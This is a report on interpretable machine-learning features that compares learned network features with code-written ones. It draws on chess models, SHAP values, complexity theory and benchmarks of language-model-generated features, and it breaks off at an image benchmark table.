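# Learned features and features written as code: which are easier to inspect and audit

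## Two kinds of feature and what an auditor asks of them

In machine learning, a feature is a number that a model computes from its input and uses to reach its output. For example, a model that predicts who will win a chess game might use the number of pawns each player has left. A person or, more recently, a language model can write a code feature as a short program. Learned features are patterns of activity that a neural network develops during training, without anyone specifying them.

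The difference matters to an auditor, who examines a model to find out what it relies on and whether it has a given fault. An auditor can read a code feature as text, but has to work out what a learned feature responds to because it consists of numbers. Chess is convenient for comparing the two because its rules are exact and people have built both kinds for the same task.

### Material difference as a program

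The simplest way to describe a chess position is to list what stands on each of the 64 squares. The full list gives the location of every piece, but any single entry reveals almost nothing about who is winning. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) contrasts this list with a single number, the material difference, which is the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's. By convention, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five, and a queen nine. The material difference predicts the winner far better than chance, since a player who is a rook ahead usually wins.

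A language model wrote a function for this in Poesia and Sampaio's experiments. In lightly simplified form it looks like this:

```python
def material_difference(board):
    "Material balance, White minus Black"
    points = {PAWN: 1, KNIGHT: 3, BISHOP: 3, ROOK: 5, QUEEN: 9, KING: 0}
    total = 0
    for piece in board:
        if piece.color == WHITE:
            total += points[piece.type]
        else:
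            total -= points[piece.type]
    return total
```

A reader can see that a bishop counts the same as a knight and that the pieces' positions don't matter. (In another function from the same experiments, a reader can see that the bishop is worth 3.25.) The line in quotation marks is a comment that describes the feature for human readers. It has no effect on what the code computes, so the description can differ from what the code does.

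### Trees, forests and each feature's share

A feature has no effect unless the predictor, the part of the model that combines features into an output, uses it. Poesia and Sampaio used decision trees as predictors. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each comparing one feature with a fixed threshold and sending the position left or right. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds a fixed prediction, such as the average outcome of the training positions that reached it.

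One path through a decision tree from the chess experiments requires a material difference below 3, a White piece count less than 1.182 times Black's, and a ratio of squares White attacks to squares Black attacks above 0.650. White's winning chances in four of the positions that reached this point were about 15, 38, 48 and 50 percent, so a single prediction for all of them would have been poor. To grow the tree further, the training algorithm looks for the feature and threshold that make the outcomes on each side of the split as uniform as possible. The contents of individual squares are poor features for this procedure because, until a path has tested all 64 squares, an untested one could still hold a queen.

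A single tree is easy to follow but tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples and averages their predictions, or takes a majority vote when the task is to choose a category. Poesia and Sampaio trained forests of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep, and compared their predictions with the evaluations of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, on positions held out from training. Forests that used raw squares reached a correlation of 0.31, and the best forest that used code features reached 0.81.

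Nobody can read 500 deep trees from end to end, however plain each feature is, so auditors often use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. It starts from the base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the input. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known. That change can depend on which features were already known, so the method averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed.

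A toy chess model has two yes-or-no features, whether White is a rook ahead and whether White's king is exposed. Each is true in half of all positions, independently of the other. The model estimates White's winning chance at 50 percent when neither is true, 90 percent when White is only a rook ahead, 30 percent when White's king is only exposed, and 50 percent when both are true. The base value is the average of these four estimates, 55 percent.

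In a position where both are true, the output is 50. If the lead becomes known first, the expected output rises to 70 (the average of 90 and 50), and learning that the king is exposed then lowers it to 50. If the exposed king becomes known first, the expected output falls to 40 (the average of 30 and 50), and learning of the lead then raises it to 50.

| Order | Rook lead | Exposed king |
|---|---|---|
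| Lead known first | 70 − 55 = +15 | 50 − 70 = −20 |
| King known first | 50 − 40 = +10 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +12.5 | −17.5 |

The shares, 55 + 12.5 − 17.5, add up to the prediction of 50. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing up an output meets all three of the following conditions. The shares must sum to the output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

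Calculating SHAP values exactly requires covering every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Practical methods approximate the calculation, and several assume that the features vary independently, which material difference and piece count do not. SHAP values also describe only the model, so +12.5 is how much the rook lead adds to this model's estimate, which may differ from what a rook is worth in a real game.

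### The same information inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors, and nobody decides what a particular neuron should compute.

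AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself. Its network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations at the end of each, and no line of it sets a rook at five points. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in those activations by fitting a probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

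score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄a₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights chosen so that the score matches the concept as closely as possible, and b is a constant. If the activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and the score measures how far along it the point lies. A learned feature can therefore be a direction, and a neuron is the special case where all the weights but one are zero.

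Probes could easily recover each player's piece count at every layer, even before training. The difference between the two counts became readable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. Since the fitting procedure penalised probes that drew on many activations, McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later layers encode the difference compactly. For Stockfish's more elaborate material score, the probe's accuracy in well-trained networks peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply, so an auditor who examined only the last layer would have missed it. The drop suggests that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

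McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's outcome using only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the fitted weights had settled near the piece values in chess textbooks.

Reading individual neurons instead of directions is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues asked three players to rate how consistently individual units of the Leela Chess Zero network responded. Neurons averaged 2.05 out of 5, and extracted features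 averaged 4.15. The features were extracted with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. The gap is wide, although there were only three raters.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for its features. For example, suppose two neurons store a material lead m and a measure of king danger k, the first as m + k and the second as m − k. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so neither can be interpreted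 alone. Yet half the sum of their activations is exactly m, so the information is intact but lies along a direction that matches neither neuron.

Stockfish has used both kinds of feature. Its *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) describes a classical evaluation that combined chess concepts written by hand by experts, and a new one that was a neural network working from basic inputs. The network gained more than 80 Elo points, enough to score about 61 percent against the older version. By 2023 the handwritten evaluation made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and was used only for positions that a material difference had nearly decided, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers removed it in version 16.1. The two kinds can still mix. In version 18 the developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, so people design part of what the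 network receives and training determines the rest.

### Five questions for an auditor

People want different things from a model's features. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, with the help of a simple model that used over 400 hand-made features. The features had plain-language names, and they still caused most of the confusion. One of them read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". A social worker needs features that make sense for the case at hand. An auditor needs to know what the model does with them, and that comes down to five questions:

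1. What does the feature compute?
2. Is its description true?
3. Does the model's output depend on it?
4. Is it a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere?
5. Can someone correct it without doing other damage?

For a feature written as code, the code and any library functions it calls specify exactly what it computes. A learned feature also has an exact formula, since every weight is recorded, but an activation in AlphaZero's tenth layer depends on all nine layers before it. To interpret a learned feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common.

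Descriptions can be wrong for either kind. A comment describes one of Poesia and Sampaio's chess features as a "weighted sum of attackers near each king". The code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square, so the feature is zero unless a king is in check. Its importance in the trained forest was 0.005, lower than that of any of the ten features listed alongside it, the highest of which was 0.329. Someone who read only the comment would think the model had a general measure of king safety.

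Lin and colleagues tested descriptions of learned features against written chess rules. For a feature described as marking the opponent's knights, the rule held every time the feature was active, and the feature was active every time the rule held. For a feature described as marking checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the rule held 67 percent of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active 10 percent of the time the rule held. They attributed the low second figure to descriptions that were broader than the features.

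An accurate description of a feature does not show that the model uses it. McGrath and colleagues warn that a successful probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept, and that it cannot establish whether the network uses the concept. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Code features can also go unused. Poesia and Sampaio trained a forest to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, and its features included some meant to capture the bird's colour, which the forest did not use.

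That forest had learned a shortcut. It classified every land bird correctly against a land background, but only 84 percent against water. For one misclassified bird, two of the three features with the largest SHAP values measured greenery. The code that counts green pixels has nothing wrong with it, so an auditor can tell that the model should not rely on it only by knowing that a land bird in front of a lake is still a land bird.

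Material difference can mislead in the same way. Until May 2026, Stockfish used a smaller, faster network for positions where the material difference exceeded a threshold. A change note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) describes a game with a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot break through despite having more pieces. Stockfish seemed to misjudge it because the material difference was over the threshold. The developers removed the small network, mainly to reduce maintenance, and the new version played only slightly worse, winning 99,181 and losing 99,760 of 386,998 test games.

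Corrections are not always so easy. Editing a line of code is simple, but a decision tree's thresholds were fitted to the old values. If the bishop's value changes, the test "material difference below 3" sorts positions differently throughout the tree, so the predictor needs retraining. McGrath and colleagues point out that changing the activations that carry one concept in a network can disturb other concepts, or push the network into states so unusual that its later computations stop making sense. There may also be more than one copy to correct. Barez and colleagues give the example of a language model's refusals, where researchers can find a direction that controls refusal but may not identify other structures that also affect it.

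### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers all five questions. Proofs can establish limits on what any checking procedure could show, but only under their stated assumptions. Benchmarks measure how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by using code features, but not whether anyone can check those features. Measurements on networks can test thousands of descriptions of learned features, but a description may be accurate for a feature that has no effect on the output. Attempts to replace part of a network with a program provide a stricter test, because the program must reproduce what that part does.

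Experiments with people test whether readers understand a feature well enough to predict or correct the model, usually on small tasks. In planted-fault tests, researchers build a flaw into a model and check whether auditors find it. The researchers know the right answer, but an artificial flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Systems in use provide evidence of real faults and costs, but they rarely show both kinds of feature doing the same job under the same conditions.

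## What "interpretable feature" means, and what theory says about checking one

Researchers often write about interpretable features but rarely define them. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 machine learning papers since 2015 that used the phrase or an equivalent. Only 30 offered even a brief definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept.

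### Competing definitions

Seven of the 30 papers defined an interpretable feature as one that a person selected or engineered, or one that resembles such a feature. Four defined it as the opposite of the features inside a neural network or those that come from principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. Both definitions favour handwritten code before anyone has examined a feature. The first also leaves it unclear how to classify a chess function that a language model wrote.

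*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) instead defines an interpretable representation by its content. The representation records whether concepts that its audience understands are present or absent, such as the words in a sentence or the objects in a photograph. A learned feature could meet this definition. An automatically generated feature could fail it if, for example, software divides a photograph along edges in the image and produces segments that match no object.

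Even "absent" can be hard to define. Sokol and Flach describe a classifier that gave one photograph an 83 percent chance of showing an Eskimo dog. When they filled every segment but one with its own average colour, the probability fell only to 77 percent, but when they used black instead, it fell to 9 percent. The average colours had left enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise the dog, although the representation listed those segments as absent.

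Other definitions are based on a test. In one study that Zytek and colleagues review, researchers gave 35 people the formula for each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer certain questions about its decisions with less work.

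### Ten properties instead of one

Zytek and colleagues replaced the single word "interpretable" with ten properties. Three describe how well a feature suits the model. A predictive feature correlates with the outcome, and a model-compatible one is in a format the model accepts. A model-ready feature is in the exact form the model's developers intended, after steps such as rescaling. The other seven properties matter more to someone trying to understand the feature.

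The table below applies those seven definitions to material difference, a principal component and a neuron. A principal component is a weighted sum of the original inputs, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Zytek and colleagues class principal components as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the inputs. The other entries are this report's application of their definitions.

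| Property | Meaning | Material difference | Principal component | Neuron in a deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses vocabulary that its users know | Yes | Only with its inputs listed | Only with a description |
| Human-worded | Phrased as its users would phrase it | Nearly ("White is a rook up" is more natural) | No | Depends on the description |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that users can reason about | Yes, for chess players | Rarely | Sometimes |
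| Meaningful | Users have reason to expect a link with the outcome | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Abstract concept | Combines inputs into an idea that experts defined | Yes | No | No |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulatable | Users can recalculate it from the raw data | Yes | Yes, given the weights | Not by hand |

The principal component is simulatable without being readable, because anyone with the weights can recalculate it and still have no idea what it represents. Zytek and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a feature called "test grade over time". The name is plain English but doesn't determine the formula, which could be the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

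A feature can also be understandable and still puzzle experts. In the child welfare project, a specialist saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a child's predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. Zytek and colleagues would call this feature understandable but not meaningful. Its plain wording made it easy to notice, and it is a good place for an auditor to start looking for a shortcut.

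Readability is therefore a weak requirement. Someone can make a neuron readable by attaching a description to it, but the description doesn't change the neuron and may be wrong.

### Four things that success can mean

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and distinguishes four outcomes that researchers tend to treat as the same: recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. Each has a counterpart for features written as code, though sometimes a much simpler one.

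Recoverability is whether an extraction method finds the features that are actually there. Researchers can measure it only when they know the true features, usually because they generated the data themselves. In one such experiment, with 128 known features, a sparse autoencoder that kept 20 active features per input recovered 98.4 percent of them. With 50 active features per input, it recovered 23.4 percent. A code feature needs no extraction, since the program is the feature, but programmers may not have thought to write a feature that the task requires.

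A feature is semantically interpretable if a description of it correctly predicts when it is active or what it does to the output, and also distinguishes it from other features. For a feature written as code, the equivalent test is whether its comment is true.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it identifies the computation the model uses. For a code feature, this depends on whether the predictor uses the feature.

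Behavioural utility is success at a stated task, and the test is the same for learned and coded features. Whether a feature is useful depends on the task. For example, features that mark a text's language can help control the language of a model's output, but removing them can help when searching across several languages.

Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example, based on earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, how an edit can succeed while the explanation behind it is wrong. A model's internal state consists of three numbers, and its output is the second plus the third. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. A researcher suspects that the difference between A and B lies along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and tests this by copying A's position along v into B:

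(0, 0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

The output for B is now the second number (1) plus the third (0), which equals A's output of 1. The test appears to confirm the researcher's theory. In normal operation, however, the model ignores the first number, the second is zero for both inputs, and the third accounts for the whole difference between their outputs. The edit copied information from a number the model ignores into one that is normally zero.

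If the same model were a line of code, `output = x2 + x3`, a reader would see that `x1` has no effect. In a network, a feature that the model uses can also appear unused, because removing it may change nothing if a second pathway does the same job.

### Is the text the computation?

The main argument for code features is that the text a person reads is the text the computer runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that, for a learned feature, "a feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior". Evidence for that hypothesis comes from examples, and the next example may contradict it. A comment on a code feature is also a hypothesis, but a reader can check it against the code.

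This advantage helps the auditor answer the first two questions, what a feature computes and whether its description is true, but it has three limits.

People rely on feature names instead of reading the code. A decision tree displays only a name and a threshold, such as `material_difference < 3`. In the chess example, the comment about attackers near each king was wrong, and someone had to read the function to find that out. When a language model has generated a large set of features, an auditor may trust most of the names without opening the functions behind them.

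Another is that code can depend on a learned component. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) produced short Python programs that play Atari games. The programs test quantities such as how far the player has moved since the previous frame. Separate software gets the positions of the objects from the game's memory rather than the screen and passes them to the programs. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read, so it would probably need a neural network to locate the objects. Its program could look exactly the same, with a variable called `ball_y`, but an auditor who wanted to know what `ball_y` responds to would have to interpret the network.

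The last limit is that a feature's code does not show what its number tracks in the world, as with the code that counted green pixels. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. "Has asthma" is about as readable as a feature can be, but reading it does not show that these patients died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of the treatment that was lowering their risk.

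A predictor's weights on readable features can also mislead. Lipton notes that a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

### Rudin's case and Lipton's objection

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can interpret from the start. The usual alternative is to explain a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time gives a wrong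 account of one decision in ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could rely on race even if COMPAS never did. Rudin also objects that nobody outside the company could inspect COMPAS to find out.

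Rudin also disputes the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. Interpreting the results and correcting the data produced larger gains. For predicting re-arrest, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1 percent of those entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error.

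These examples all involve structured data, in which each column already means something. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. The claim about accuracy is therefore strongest where good features are easy to write as code.

Lipton had raised a difficulty for this position two years earlier. "Interpretable" could mean at least three things about how a model works:

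- **Simulatability:** a person can go through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it will always reach the same solution.

Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable in the first sense. A linear model with thousands of inputs, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed to make one prediction. A tree may have thousands of branches while each prediction follows one short path, so a person could check a decision without understanding the whole tree.

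In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) report that a single tree for recognising handwritten digits needed about 320 splits and was 96.4 percent accurate. A random forest reached 99.3 percent with about 38,000 splits. Kohler and colleagues say that earlier methods produced programs with too many rules to interpret. They limited their own programs to a few dozen tests, which was enough to match or beat a neural network on six of eight Atari games but not to control two simulated legged robots.

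Giving a decision tree more elaborate features can shrink it. On a set of breast tumour measurements, Good and colleagues' ordinary tree averaged 13 splits and 93.5 percent accuracy. When the method could also learn weighted sums of the measurements as features, the average fell to 1.3 splits and accuracy rose to 97.2 percent. The tree became trivial to read, but each split now tested a combination of measurements instead of a single one. Good and colleagues acknowledge that more expressive features are probably less interpretable. Lipton similarly notes that highly engineered inputs can fail the test of decomposability.

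Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin's definition of interpretability varies by field and usually requires a model to be sparse, on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so not every tree qualifies. By that standard, Poesia and Sampaio's forest of 500 deep trees is not interpretable, even though each of its features is a short program. Code features make a model more decomposable, but whether anyone can follow the whole model depends on how many features there are and what the predictor does with them.

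### Questions a computer can answer exactly

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates that imitate a whole model. A narrow question about the original model can be answered exactly, but computing the answer may take too long. Barceló and colleagues worked out how long several such questions take to answer.

They considered models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Suppose a chess model has 20 such features and predicts a White win only when White is a rook ahead and White's king is not exposed. In some position both conditions hold, and the model predicts a win. An auditor could ask four things about that prediction:

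1. What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse it? (Here, one.)
2. Does a given set of features guarantee it, whatever the others are? (The rook lead and the safe king together do.)
3. What is the smallest set that guarantees it? (Those same two features.)
4. If only some features are known, what share of the possible cases gets the same output? (With only the rook lead known, half.)

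For this model the answers are obvious. The table shows what happens as models grow. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although this is unproved. The column for forests and the row for SHAP values come from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the features vary independently when calculating SHAP values.

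| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Multi-layer network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the output | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Whether a given set guarantees the output | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees the output | Hard | Fast | Harder still | Harder still |
| Share of cases with a given output | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| SHAP values | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

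The first question is easy to answer for a decision tree because a computer can work upwards from the leaves. It assigns zero to each leaf with the opposite prediction and infinity to each leaf with the same prediction. At each test, it adds one to the number from the branch that the position doesn't take, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' numbers. The number at the top is the answer, and the computer visits each test only once.

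To check whether a set of features guarantees a decision tree's output, the computer discards every branch that contradicts those features and checks whether the remaining leaves agree. Counting cases also takes one pass up the tree. A network has no such structure to exploit. With two of the 20 features fixed, the other 18 have 262,144 combinations, and each additional unfixed feature doubles that number.

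Finding the smallest set that guarantees the output is hard even for a single tree. Each set is easy to check, but there are very many to try. For networks, the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe would remain hard even if the hard problems in the table's first row could be solved instantly.

Networks are difficult because they can compute logical formulas. A neuron with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 computes "not", since it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A neuron that adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1 computes "and", since it produces 1 only if every input is 1. Barceló and colleagues use these neurons to build a network equivalent to any formula made of "and", "or" and "not". Counting the inputs that make a formula true is a classic hard problem, so counting the inputs that make a network output 1 must be hard too.

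The same proof shows that counting the inputs that make a feature true can be just as hard for code as for a network, even when the code is one long logical formula with no loops and nothing hidden. Being able to read every line does not mean that a person or a computer can quickly work out what the lines do together.

Forests lose most of the advantages of single trees. Bassan and colleagues proved that the questions stay hard even when every tree is tiny, because the difficulty comes from combining the votes. Using fewer trees helps, because for every question in the table except the smallest guaranteeing set, their methods take time on the order of mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. With 100 leaves per tree, three trees give a million combinations and 500 trees give 10 to the power of 1,000.

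These results support the common view that trees are easier to interpret than networks, but they describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. They also depend on the question asked, since linear models are easier to interpret than trees on one question and harder on another. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds that, for trees and networks, choosing features that guarantee the output is harder for a single decision than for the whole model, while the reverse is true for linear models. Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability is not definitive, since most definitions involve human judgement.

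### From features back to the chessboard

When a tree's inputs are code features, the fast methods have another problem. Like many approximations of SHAP values, they assume that features can change independently, but material difference and piece count cannot. The smallest change that reverses a prediction might therefore be one that no chess position could produce. To find out which piece on the board made the difference, an auditor has to analyse the tree together with the code that computes its features, and no algorithm can do this kind of analysis for all code.

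In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program that reads another program's text, finds out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running forever if the other program stops and stopping if it runs forever. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the procedure cannot exist.

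The same problem affects features, because for any program we can write a feature that runs it and then returns 1. A procedure that could determine whether any given feature ever returns 1 could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

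Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular program. A program without loops or calls to itself runs each line at most once, so it always stops. If its input also has a fixed size, a computer could in principle test every possible input. The function for material difference contains a loop, but it repeats at most 64 times, so a programmer could write it out as 64 separate steps. Any library functions that a feature calls must meet the same conditions.

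Testing every input is rarely practical. With 13 possible contents for each square, a chessboard has about 2 × 10⁷¹ arrangements, most of them illegal. For a short program, a checker can go through the paths instead of the inputs. A function with ten yes-or-no tests and no loops has at most 1,024 paths, and the checker can work out which conditions lead to each path and what the function returns there.

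An ordinary multi-layer network has no loops either, so Turing's limit does not apply to it, and in this respect it is easier to analyse than an arbitrary program. But its size makes it hard to check exhaustively. Each neuron acts like a yes-or-no test, so a layer as large as AlphaZero's has up to 2 to the power of 16,384 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Only a tiny fraction of these can occur on a real chessboard, but an auditor has no simple way to list them. A code feature is easier to check exhaustively only if it is short.

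## Benchmarks of models built from code features

People used to write most code features by hand, which limited how many there were. A language model can now write a thousand of them for a few dollars. Researchers have used these generated features to measure how accurate a model can get when all of its features are code, and how much code it needs.

### Two ways to ask for features

LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations), by Poesia and Sampaio, combines code features with a random forest. A language model writes the features in Python, and the trained forest runs without the language model. Two algorithms determine the requests sent to the language model.

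F2, short for Features FunSearch, repeats four steps:

1. Train a random forest on all the features written so far.
2. Score each feature by its importance, which is its share of the total improvement that the forest's splits achieve.
3. Show the language model the code and scores of the most important features, along with a random selection of the others.
4. Ask for ten new features, and discard any that crash, run for too long or return an invalid number.

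After 100 rounds there are at most 1,000 features. In one round that Poesia and Sampaio show, the highest-scoring feature compared how many squares each side's knights, bishops, rooks and queens attack. Material difference came second at 0.199, and the difference in legal moves came third at 0.165.

F2 scores the whole list of features again in every round. Scoring each feature only once, by how much the error falls when it joins the list, would favour features added early. Suppose the first feature cuts the error from 30 percent to 20. The fiftieth would have cut it from 30 to 15 on its own, but the error is already down to 12 when it is added, and it only brings the error to 11. The first feature would keep the higher score, and the language model would keep imitating it even though it is the weaker of the two.

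D-ID3, or Dynamic ID3, is based on a tree-building algorithm from the 1980s and grows a single tree. In each round, it finds the leaf that accounts for the most error and gives the language model the path of tests leading there, along with some of the training examples that reached it. The language model suggests features that might tell those examples apart. D-ID3 tries these features and the ones it requested earlier for tests higher up the same path, then splits the leaf with the best one.

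Four of the positions on the chess path described earlier, which starts with a material difference below 3, are worth about 15, 38, 48 and 50 percent to White. Predicting the average, 38, for all four gives a total squared error of about 750. In the position worth 15 percent, Black has two bishops and White has none, while in the other three the sides have equal numbers. A feature that subtracted Black's bishops from White's would separate that position from the rest and reduce the total to about 80.

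D-ID3 runs for up to 1,000 rounds, then discards its tree and keeps the features the tree used. For both algorithms, Poesia and Sampaio then trained a new forest on the finished list of features. The forest can use a feature anywhere, even if the language model wrote it for a few positions in one branch of the first tree, so an auditor can't assume that the feature still serves its original purpose.

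### Chess: level with a network until the network gets more data

The chess forests learned from 200,000 positions to predict Stockfish's evaluations. For comparison, Poesia and Sampaio trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 50 million positions. They also tested how well each model chose moves when it scored the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best score. The two versions of each algorithm used different OpenAI models to write the features.

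| Model | Training positions | Correlation with Stockfish | Chose Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | – | 11.4% |
| Forest on raw squares | 200,000 | 0.306 | 14.5% |
| F2, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.783 | 16.7% |
| F2, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.762 | 31.4% |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.806 | 17.2% |
| D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.789 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 0.795 | 30.3% |
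| Transformer | 500 million | – | 58.5% |

Besides lifting the forest far above its result on raw squares, the best code features let it match a transformer that saw 250 times as many positions. (The lead of about three percentage points in choosing moves could be chance, since there were only 1,000 test positions.)

With more training data, however, the transformer outperforms the forests. Its original developers trained it on 500 million positions, and it found Stockfish's top move 58.5 percent of the time. Poesia and Sampaio saw negligible gains from training their forests on more than 200,000 positions, so more data would not have closed the gap. Comparing the models by number of training positions also slightly favors the forests, because the language models that wrote their features had already learned about passed pawns and king safety from human writing, whereas the transformer was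 trained from scratch.

The forest with the highest correlation was also one of the worst at choosing moves, at 17.2 percent. Poesia and Sampaio note the mismatch but don't explain it. The features may have been too coarse. To choose a move, a model has to compare positions that are almost identical, and material difference is the same after every move that doesn't capture a piece or promote a pawn. One of GPT-4o mini's features was a six-line function that adds up piece values. GPT-5 mini wrote a 51-line function that measures how close each side's pawns are to promotion and gives extra weight to those with no enemy pawn in their way. If finer features explain the better chess, the improvement came with longer code.

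Another limit, which Poesia and Sampaio point out, is that each of their features starts from the raw input and can't use the result of another feature, whereas each layer of a deep network builds on the one before. This restriction helps auditors, who can understand each function without reading the other 999. Removing it might improve results on chess, but auditors would then have to read all the functions a feature depends on to understand it.

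### Images: the missing comparison is with raw pixels

Poesia and Sampaio also tested LeaPR on two standard sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.8 | 90.94 |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.71 | 89.54 |
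| D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 96.91 | 88.51 |
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6 | 88.29 |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 93.71 | 83.80 |
| F2, GPT-5 mini | 92.54 | 85.77 |
| F2, GPT-4o mini | 89.26 | 80.26 |

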